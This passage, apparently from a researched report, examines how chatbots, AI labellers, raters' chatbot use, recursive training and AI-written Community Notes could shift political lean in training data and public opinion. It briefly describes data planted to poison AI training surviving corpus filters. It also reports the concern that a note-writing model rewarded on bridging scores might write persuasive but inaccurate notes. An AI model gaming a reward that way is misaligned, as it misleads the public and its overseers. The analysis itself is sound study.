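Every figure is well below 67.5%, and no set of instructions helped all three models. The models labelled too many tweets as neither for nor against, which Kotte calls "neutrality bias". If a developer trained a model on such labels, people's views on abortion would look less divided in the data than they are. This suggests that model labellers may mute partisanship rather than amplify it.

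But Kotte's figures do not show that the models understated both sides equally, because the study does not report a separate error rate for supportive tweets. If Zephyr had found the right number of supportive tweets while labelling only 27.9% of tweets as opposed, opponents would have outnumbered supporters by 1.7 to 1 in its labels instead of 4.1 to 1. Since opposition to abortion is mainly a conservative position, these errors would have made the tweets look more left-wing than they were.

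Labelling errors can also make text look harsher. In another of Kotte's tests, the reference labels counted 43.0% of tweets as hate speech, but Mistral counted 75.2% and Qwen2.5 counted 70.6%. Zephyr also counted 43.0%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors cancelled out, so a developer who checked only the total would have thought Zephyr accurate.

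The results may not carry over to preference data. Kotte asked models to label single tweets, whereas a judge model compares two answers. A model that is poor at recognising a stance might still choose fairly between answers. The evidence on stance also comes from one topic and three small models. Kotte cites earlier studies in which language models labelled some political texts better than crowdworkers or experts did.

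A judge model could also amplify a political preference by choosing consistently. In the earlier pooling example, 62% of ratings favoured answer A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.49. A single judge model with the majority's preference might choose A every time, and the gap would then keep widening as long as training continued, even if the judge's preference were no stronger than the raters'.

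### Raters who use chatbots

Even when a developer pays people for their judgements, a chatbot may do some of the work. The best-known early evidence comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk a dollar each time they summarised a medical abstract, and collected 46 different summaries. They chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT.

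General detection tools worked poorly on such text. GPTZero, for example, caught only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had produced with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as model-written, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the stricter estimate is wide, from 20% to 45%.

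The researchers checked the results against a record of keystrokes. The classifier labelled all five summaries that involved no pasting as human-written. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, since many people had copied passages from the original abstract, but text pasted from neither the abstract nor the person's own notes probably comes from a chatbot. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract, the classifier labelled ten as model-written.

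A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use chatbots and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. The chatbot-assisted summaries were good but unusually similar to one another.

More recent figures are similar. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. This figure is self-reported, and some people may not admit to using a chatbot for fear of losing work. It also counts anyone who used one at all, so the share of answers that chatbots write could be much lower.

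All these estimates concern writing, but most preference data come from clicks. A click leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Choosing between two answers also takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less reason to ask a chatbot. But comparing two long answers about tax policy can be tedious, and pasting both into a chatbot is easy.

Researchers could look for raters whose choices match a chatbot's unusually often, but they would need to know how often the two would agree without copying. Suppose honest raters agree with a chatbot on 65% of pairs and raters who copy it agree on 95%. If overall agreement is 74%, 30% of the raters are copying. But if honest raters agree on 70% of pairs, the same overall figure means only 16% are copying. To measure the honest rate, researchers would need a comparison group they could watch at work.

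Asking raters to explain their choices gives detectors some text to examine. Community Alignment collected explanations for some comparisons and removed more than 350 raters for repeatedly failing quality or performance checks. Some of them were suspected of writing their explanations with AI tools, but the paper does not report how many. An AI-written explanation also does not prove that a chatbot made the choice, since a rater could choose without AI and then ask a chatbot to explain why.

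No published study appears to have measured chatbot use by raters who compare answers to political questions. If such use is common, partisan differences in preference data could shrink, because Democrats and Republicans who consulted the same chatbot would tend to give the same ratings. The chatbot's political lean would then appear in the data as a view shared by both parties, and balancing the number of Democratic and Republican raters would not remove it.

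## When models learn from text and people they have influenced

A chatbot's answers can end up on web pages that developers later collect to train its successors. Reading them can also change the opinions of people who write such pages or rate later models' answers.

### Training on the last generation's posts

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested on a small scale what happens when models learn from text partly written by earlier models. They trained a base model on 8,000 human-written texts, had it write posts, and added those posts to a pool with newly sampled human ones. They then trained a fresh base model on 4,000 posts from the pool and had it write the next batch. They ran each chain for 20 generations and repeated it five times. Each fresh model came from one of four families of small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

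With ordinary tweets, a one-sixteenth share of model-written posts in each batch caused almost no change over the 20 generations. Shares of one eighth and one quarter caused growing losses of quality and variety, but raising the share above one half caused little further loss. Results differed with other human texts. Tweets by US senators, for example, led to only small losses.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains on 800 groups of texts that differed in six properties. Losses tended to be larger where the human texts had varied wording and smaller where they were high quality. Quality fell less where the texts covered a wide range of meanings. When models learned from tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the losses in one kind of text rarely depended on the properties of the others (only 3 of 21 significant effects were between different kinds of text). Large numbers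 of model-written shopping pages might therefore have little effect on how a model writes about politics, though the experiment did not test that case.

For the political test, the researchers used senators' tweets from 2021. They made five starting sets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing half of the collection and the rest from the right-wing half. A larger Llama model scored the lean of the generated tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

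Over the generations, strongly partisan tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of mildly partisan ones barely changed. The tweets remained political. Kovač and colleagues report that the average lean shrank when the human tweets were far to the left or right, grew when they were moderately left, and switched to the left when they were moderately right.

A pull towards one resting point slightly left of centre would produce all three outcomes. Suppose that point is 45. A chain that starts at 20 or 80 moves towards the centre, so its lean shrinks. A chain that starts at 48 moves a little further left, and one that starts at 53 crosses from right to left. On this reading, the moderately left chains show amplification only up to a limit, and no chain in the experiment keeps moving towards an extreme.

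When Kovač and colleagues left out the neutral tweets, the tilt to the left became clearer. They suggest that there are two tendencies, one towards neutral content and one towards the left. Chains that used a single model family gave similar results, though the pull to the left was slightly stronger for Falcon3 and weaker for Llama.

It is unclear what caused the leftward pull. Every generation began with a fresh base model, so a lean from that model's original training corpus could have entered the chain 20 times. The researchers checked the judge's quality scores against human ratings but report no such check of its political scores. A constant bias in the judge could not create a drift between generations, but it could misplace the centre and change which chains count as "moderately left". The experiment also had no raters, and no readers who could ignore or delete a bad post.

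### Why rare viewpoints disappear first

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when models learn repeatedly from model-written text. Part of the damage comes from sampling. If one post in 1,000 expresses a certain view and the next model learns from 1,000 randomly chosen posts, there is a 37% chance that none of them expresses it. For a view found in one post in ten, the chance is practically zero. If each model learns only from the previous model's text, a view that disappears cannot come back, so rare views are gradually lost while common ones remain. New human text can restore a lost view, and keeping old human text in the training data slows the loss. Collapse therefore favours political views that are already common in the training data, which may not be those at the centre of public opinion.

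### How much of the web is model-written

The best current estimate is that about 24% of pages across the web in August 2026 were written or edited by a language model. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive where developers get much of their training text. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

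Programs that detect model-written text make mistakes, and this study corrects for them. Any page that a detector flagged in an archive from before 2022 was almost certainly a false alarm, which gave the researchers a false-alarm rate on real web pages. Collections of known model-written text showed how many such pages the detector missed. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

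The main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of older pages in English as model-written and caught about 72.5% of fully model-written English text. If it flagged 27% of today's English pages, the true share would be (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 33%. The full method also lets error rates vary by type of page and adds a second detector for English. That detector was barely better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

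Three other studies counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran the same detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive month by month until May 2025. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites by combining a detector's scores for 15 pages from each.

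| Study | What it counted | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, by mid-2025 | 35% |
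| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly model-written, January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

The gap between 10% and 32.8% is surprising because both figures describe English pages in the same archive and rely on the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for detection errors, but a correction with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise their figure only to about 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices, such as the detector's threshold, the exclusion of short pages and the part of each page that the detector read. The rise in AI-generated text is well established, but estimates of its level could be off by a factor of two or more.

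The two 35% figures agree more closely, and both are for new text. But as Pew Research Center explains in its methodology, only 10–15% of pages give a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

None of these studies measured politics, and political text may differ from the average page. Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share at 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu. It was 27.5% among sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, such as small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% among those with the most. They also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. A corpus built largely from news and government pages would therefore contain less model-written text than the web average.

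There is some evidence that model-written websites vary less in meaning than other websites. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar sites were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Model-written sites averaged 0.070 and the others 0.053. The first figure is about a third higher, but both are close to zero, and a difference in topics could explain the gap, since model-written sites more often sell goods and services. Model-written pages were also about twice as positive in tone. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of model-written text and factual errors or uniformity of style.

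### What survives filtering

Developers discard most of what a web crawl collects, so model-written text could make up a much larger or smaller share of a training corpus than of the web. No published study gives a general estimate of how often ordinary model-written pages pass filtering, but several results suggest that standard filters do not reliably remove them.

He and Govindan counted only pages that had passed the quality filter of Dolma, an earlier corpus in the same series as Dolma 3. The filter rejects repetitive text, long lists and other material that is not prose. It passed about 85% of the English pages that were long enough to test, and a fifth of the sites left after filtering were mostly model-written. Such a filter is meant to keep fluent prose, which models produce easily. According to the abstract of their study, Barbaro and colleagues also detected generated text in FineWeb,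 an open corpus that had already been filtered.

The amount of text planted to spoil AI training that gets into a corpus depends on the filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran Poison Fountain, a collection of such text, through three standard procedures for building a corpus. C4's procedure kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. But DCLM's procedure is very strict with all text, and kept only 1.2% of FineWeb. A classifier that rates pages for educational quality scored the planted text above genuine FineWeb pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), about 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed filters based on Dolma 3's.

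Developers also deliberately add model-written text to training data. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a model rewrote web documents, and training on equal amounts of rewritten and ordinary web text improved the trained model's performance. Barbaro and colleagues found the opposite for uncontrolled generated text from the web. A model trained on less text, all of it written by humans, did better. The origin and selection of the text seem to matter as well as its quantity. If a company rewrites half its corpus, 50% of the corpus is model-written regardless of how much generated text is on the web, but a conservative editorial may still be conservative after rewriting.

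Counting model-written pages could also understate their influence. In Kovač and colleagues' experiment, chains based on Wikipedia lost the most variety when the share of model-written text was intermediate rather than highest. The researchers suspect that models learn more readily from text that resembles their own output, as other models' text tends to. A toy simulation with that assumption reproduced the pattern.

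### Opinions after using a slanted assistant

Models can also learn from people they have influenced. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published the best-known early experiment on this influence, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Their posts moved towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey immediately afterwards.

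Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2024) asked about 300 Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on little-known policies and divide up a city budget, with help from a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. People's choices moved towards the chatbot's slant even when it was the opposite of their own. In later experiments with more than 2,500 participants, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that biased writing assistants similarly shifted people's views on issues such as the death penalty. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

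These experiments measured opinions soon after one session, so they provide little evidence about whether the change lasts. Most evidence on duration comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. This reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. In a much larger study of political issues, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly two fifths of the initial shift remained after a month. An assistant that merely phrases things with a slant would probably have a smaller effect per conversation, but people might use it every day for years.

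A person's shift toward a model's political views is best measured for the feedback loop as a fraction of the initial gap between them. Someone at 50 on a 100-point scale who uses a model at 80 and ends up at 53 has closed a tenth of the gap. The effect on the whole public also depends on how many people are exposed. Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of American adults use chatbots. If each of them closed a fifth of the gap, the public would close a tenth on average. The figure may be lower because many users never discuss politics with a chatbot, but people can also pick up a model's framing from articles that someone else wrote with it.

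The direction of the effect depends on whether everyone sees the same slant. The small personalised slant in ChatGPT's answers would reinforce each user's support for their own party instead of moving the public in one direction.

### A fixed bias spreading through a network

People who never use a chatbot may still read posts that a model has edited. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve human-written posts while preserving their meaning, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years. They used classifiers to score each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing.

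The edits moved opinions systematically, and different model families mostly moved them in the same directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of every subject in one set except atheism. The set included feminism, legal abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The model made posts warmer towards both Clinton and Trump, so it does not have a simple party lean and may just make writing sound more positive. That would fit Dolezal and colleagues' finding on tone and the models' support for almost every proposal in the Swedish writing tasks. But positive writing still has political effects if one side's position happens to be the one phrased as support.

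Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled how such edits would spread. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see in others' posts. The weight on the original opinion is called stubbornness. The language model edits every post, moving it partway towards its neutral point.

Suppose people start with an average opinion of 0.50, the model's neutral point is 0.80, and editing closes a tenth of the gap. One edit moves the average post by 0.03. Readers adjust, write slightly more favourable posts, and the model edits those too. If the editing strength is p and everyone has stubbornness λ, then in an evenly balanced network the final shift is the one-off shift multiplied by:

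(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)p)

With λ at 0.2 and p at 0.1, the multiplier is about 2.9, so opinion settles near 0.59 instead of 0.53. With λ at 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.9, so the network slightly weakens the bias. Opinion can never pass the model's neutral point.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom had their posts edited by a language model, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. That is the largest ratio across many settings, and a ratio can be large because the one-off shift is tiny. The users' stubbornness and starting opinions were assumptions. The editing model was not retrained, so the simulation shows how an unchanging bias could move public opinion, but not how that change in opinion could affect later models.

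### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds the step in which the model learns from the people it has influenced. The paper proposes that this loop will eventually make a population converge on beliefs that may be false and that new evidence can hardly change.

The mechanism is double counting. A person tells an AI that a policy works, the AI learns this, and the person later hears it back as though it were independent confirmation. The person becomes more confident, and the AI then learns that greater confidence. Qiu and colleagues modelled people who keep making noisy but honest measurements of some quantity while exchanging beliefs with one AI. A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as equal to one's own. If the AI's trust in each of n people is a, and each person's trust in the AI is b, the group reaches the truth when n × a × b is below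 1 and locks in to an error when it is above 1. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in.

This condition looks easy to meet with millions of users because it treats each extra person as adding to the AI's confidence. If the AI instead gave everyone together the weight of a single person, a would be 1/n and the condition would become b > 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual usually falls as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge counteract the loop.

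They illustrated the idea with a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority that summarised everyone's beliefs and reported back. The four topics included whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal Supreme Court justice, should have retired earlier. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the scale, whereas Kovač and colleagues' tweets drifted towards neutral. The simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so agreement was likely from the start. The extremes may also reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises a crowd.

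Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied some of Olmo 3's prompts. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could study. An analysis that followed the most active 1% of users also pointed to less variety after new versions, but only two of its six measures were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

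A one-way effect could produce the same pattern. If a new version answered in a way that invited narrower follow-up questions, users' messages would become less varied even if no model had learned from them. Qiu and colleagues also could not check whether OpenAI trained the new versions on messages that older ones had influenced. And a fall in variety has no political direction, since people could discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing about them as much as before. They call the evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments with real users.

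### The arithmetic of amplification

A simple model combines the two routes. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let h0 be the public's lean without AI, h its lean with AI, and m the chatbot's lean, all measured from the political centre:

h = (1 − k)h0 + km

m = g[(1 − s)h + sm]

Here k is the model's pull on people, s is the model-written share of the training text, and g is the gain from training. A model leans 20% further than the text it learned from if g is 1.2, and 20% less if g is 0.8.

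Part of the training text's lean comes from earlier models. Some comes directly, through s, and some through people, who write the remaining 1 − s but have absorbed a fraction k of the model's lean. Together these make up c = s + (1 − s)k. With k = 0.1 and s = 0.3, c is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. Solving the two equations gives:

m = g(1 − c)h0 / (1 − gc)

For g = 1.2, this is 1.2 × 0.63 / (1 − 0.444), so m settles at 1.36 h0. For g = 0.8, it settles at 0.72 h0. The loop amplifies a lean when g is above 1 and dampens it when g is below 1, while s and k affect only by how much.

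| Gain g | Pull on people k | Model-written share s | Chatbot's lean m | Public's lean h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 h0 | 1.00 h0 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.36 h0 | 1.04 h0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.52 h0 | 1.15 h0 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.86 h0 | 1.09 h0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.72 h0 | 0.97 h0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.59 h0 | 0.96 h0 |

In the 1.36 case, one round of training on purely human text would give 1.20, so the loop adds 0.16. Most of that increase comes from model-written text on the web. Without it (s = 0), the chatbot's influence on people would raise its lean only to 1.23. The public's lean barely changes because each person keeps 90% of their original lean.

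Most of the change also comes early. Starting from 1.20, successive generations would reach 1.29, 1.33 and 1.35. The lean would grow without limit only if gc reached 1, which with these values of k and s requires a gain of about 2.7 in every generation. A smaller gain would be enough if model-written text and people's reliance on chatbots both increased.

Kovač and colleagues' experiment suggests that the model lacks something. A gain can only stretch or shrink an existing lean, so a perfectly balanced public would always produce a balanced chatbot. Their chains also moved to the left, which is better described as a constant push, b, that each round of training adds:

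m = g[(1 − s)h + sm] + b

The loop enlarges this push even when the gain is below 1. With g = 0.8 and c = 0.37 as before, a training push of 8 points to the left, on a scale from −100 (left) to 100 (right), accumulates to 8 / (1 − 0.296), or about 11 points. A public at −60 would then produce a chatbot at −54, a public at −10 would produce one at −19, and a public at +10 would produce one at −4. The chatbot's lean is weaker than the public's in the first case, stronger in the second and on the opposite side in the third, as in the experiment.

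Researchers have good estimates of the model-written share of web pages, but not of s, the model-written share of the text that companies train on. The two can differ because a training corpus may contain years of older, human-written pages, which lower s, or text that the developer had a model rewrite, which raises it. Most of the model-written text will come from several companies' models, so the m that enters through s is the average lean of many chatbots rather than the lean of one.

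The experiments show that the pull represented by k exists and can last for weeks. They do not measure k in ordinary use across a whole population, including people who follow politics closely, ignore the chatbot's views or react against them. Its value may also differ for the people who matter most to training. For instance, raters who ask a chatbot for help could pass on its political lean without changing their own opinions.

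The gain g is the most important quantity, but its value is the least well known. Kovač and colleagues' results suggest that g is below 1 for strongly partisan text, but their models were small and trained by imitation alone. Preference training could raise g by magnifying small majorities among ratings, and developers could lower it by training for balance. To measure g for a commercial chatbot, researchers would need the political lean of its training text and of its answers on the same scale, and companies publish neither.

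Researchers can no longer directly observe h0, the political lean the public would have without AI. Surveys and web pages from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 provide a starting value, but elections, wars and prices would have changed people's politics since then even without AI.

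## Ways of collecting ratings that correct for partisanship

One way to limit partisan effects on a chatbot is to combine ratings differently. In the earlier pooling example, 60% of raters belong to one political group and 40% to another, and answer A satisfies 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one. Suppose the alternative, answer B, satisfies 60% of each group.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
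|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all ratings | 62% | 60% | A |
| Give the two groups equal weight | 55% | 60% | B |
| Look only at the less satisfied group | 20% | 60% | B |

Equal weighting and a rule that counts only the less satisfied group do not always give the same result. If A satisfied the whole larger group and 30% of the smaller one, it would score 65% and win under equal weighting, but B would still win under the other rule. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity in Ali and colleagues' experiment, but it would still pool the groups, so A would win.

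Bridging gives credit to content when people who usually disagree both rate it well. Its largest test is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Contributors write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a note appeared to the public if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. In February 2022 the company replaced this vote with an algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*. It models every rating as a sum:

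rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term measures how generously a person rates notes in general. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes the note term as an average of the note's ratings after subtracting each rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The public sees a note only if its note term is at least 0.40.

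The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without data on their party affiliation. It chooses all the numbers together so that the sums come close to the real ratings, and people who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint numbers. It also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for the rater and note terms as for viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and attributes the rest to the note.

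Suppose answers A and B from the opening example were notes, the general average is 0.2, every rater is equally generous, and the algorithm places the two groups at +1 and −1. Ignoring the penalties, the numbers that fit are:

- **Note A:** a note term of 0.35 and a viewpoint of 0.35, which gives 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.2 for the smaller.
- **Note B:** a note term of 0.40 and a viewpoint of 0, which gives 0.6 for both.

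Only B reaches the threshold, but this depends on where zero falls between the groups. If the algorithm placed them at +0.8 and −1.2, so that the average rater was at zero, A's note term would be 0.42 and A would win again. The penalties and the whole body of ratings determine where zero falls, so the formula does not guarantee the two sides equal weight. X adds a separate rule that excludes notes with a strong viewpoint, whatever their note term.

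Bridging is also slow. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that X shows about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta's version shows 6%. One reason is that the penalty on the note term works like nine extra ratings of zero. To reach the threshold, a note with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76 after the subtractions, while a note with 100 needs 0.44. A favourable rating can also lower a note's score if the rater's viewpoint already explains most of the approval.

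Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its support on each side is at least as strong as the support behind several notes that X has already shown. On 857,256 past notes, the rule published about three quarters of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 that X had not. Independent raters graded these additional notes about as highly as the notes that only X's system published. Some of the delay therefore comes from X requiring many ratings, rather than from it requiring agreement between opponents.

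### What changed after the vote ended

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed users outside the programme to see whether bridging picked better notes. In December 2021, Democrats found its choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The researchers used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage. In a second survey four months later, nearly 80% of Democrats but about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

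*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people active in both periods. Negative ratings became more common but followed camp lines less closely. The new algorithm also left more notes without a verdict.

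Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of the notes and scored the later ones higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Bertani and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the new algorithm from the effects of other changes on the platform, such as growth in the number of contributors. Because the old rule required 84% approval, their comparison does not show how bridging would perform against simply pooling ordinary preference data.

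### Agreement and accuracy

Raters on both sides can approve a note that is wrong, and an accurate note can fail because one side rejects it. If answer A in the opening example were an accurate correction and answer B an evasion, the bridging rule would select B.

Agreement has been a good guide to accuracy on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But reliable sources settle many questions about vaccines and fewer about immigration or taxes.

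Agreement among raters becomes less informative if they try to predict it. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors by how often their ratings matched the final verdict on a note, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before writing notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, estimated contributors' viewpoints before and after this change. The share of contributors in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained in it moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how they rated a note and how closely their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

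Bertani and colleagues interpret a similar convergence earlier that year as a sign that people had begun to judge notes across party lines, whereas Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the convergence they found as strategic conformity. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a person who has become more open-minded may give the same rating as one who is guessing the majority's verdict. After September 2022, the number of notes on controversial topics fell relative to other topics, which fits the conformity explanation better, though both studies are observational.

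Companies that collect preference data face the same risk when they screen raters by how often they agree with other raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent after the model adjusts for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. In their tests, this method predicted unseen ratings better than X's did.

### More than two camps

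Community Notes places every rater on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions, while a third helped very little. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. A study of 13 countries that they cite gives the first interpretation some outside support, because it found that X's viewpoint numbers matched a left-right scale. They base the second interpretation mostly on the topics furthest along that line, chiefly COVID-19 and Ukraine.

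The second line affects which notes the public sees. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the line to the model would not get these notes published, because their note terms would stay low. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides or only one. A developer who balanced Democrats and Republicans would face the same decision about people who trust official sources and people who don't.

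Another problem is that small languages can have too few raters. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes, mostly because the Greek notes had fewer raters. The gap disappeared once Andreou and Sirivianos allowed for the number of ratings each note received. To get bridged ratings from every country, a company would need enough raters on each side of each country's own divisions.

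### AI writers and ratings as a training signal

The ratings on Community Notes can also train a language model. In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues, some of whom worked on Community Notes, proposed this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it has three steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how different types of rater would rate a note.
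2. Put the predicted ratings through the bridging formula to calculate the note term.
3. Use the note term as the reward when training the model that writes notes.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one would keep each group's ratings separate until the formula combined them, so a note that only the larger group liked would get a lower reward.

X opened the system to AI writers soon afterwards, though people still do all the rating. In its announcement of 1 July 2025, quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), X said that ratings could help to develop less biased AI and called this "a powerful feedback loop". By November 2025, eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's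 *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) built an AI system called the Community Writer at SpaceXAI, X's parent company, and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The system wrote 52% of the notes shown to the public in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, so people's ratings already influence a model whose notes other people then rate. Outsiders would find this training hard to copy because X's terms forbid using its content to train foundation or frontier models.

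This is a working example of a loop between raters and a model, but it need not amplify a political lean, because the bridging formula, if it works as intended, rewards notes that both sides accept. However, among posts with a published note, 42% had proposals only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative, but raters may have had little to choose from, as with the similar chatbot answers in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' study.

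*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the most informative independent test. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers' AI writer published 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes 0.098 higher than the human notes, left-leaning raters scored them 0.095 higher, and right-leaning raters scored them only 0.012 higher. In the main model, the AI notes' advantage disappears at a rater viewpoint of about +0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left.

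Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. That is true of the group averages, but a gain of 0.012 is very small, and raters far to the right probably preferred the human notes. The cause could be the notes' framing, their sources or the label that marked them as AI-written. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have missed this difference between raters.

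A smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes reached the public (13.1% against 18.0%), but the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker included only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher note terms than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

More human feedback does not always improve a note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined notes that an AI drafted and then revised using raters' suggestions. Raters found these notes less helpful than ordinary notes written by either people or AI.

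Li and colleagues warned that a model rewarded on the note term might learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate, or might settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Raters have kept some errors from the public, including AI notes described by CJR that said Donald Trump was no longer president. But one false AI draft, which dated a video of a 2025 protest to 2017, spread through screenshots even though raters never approved it.

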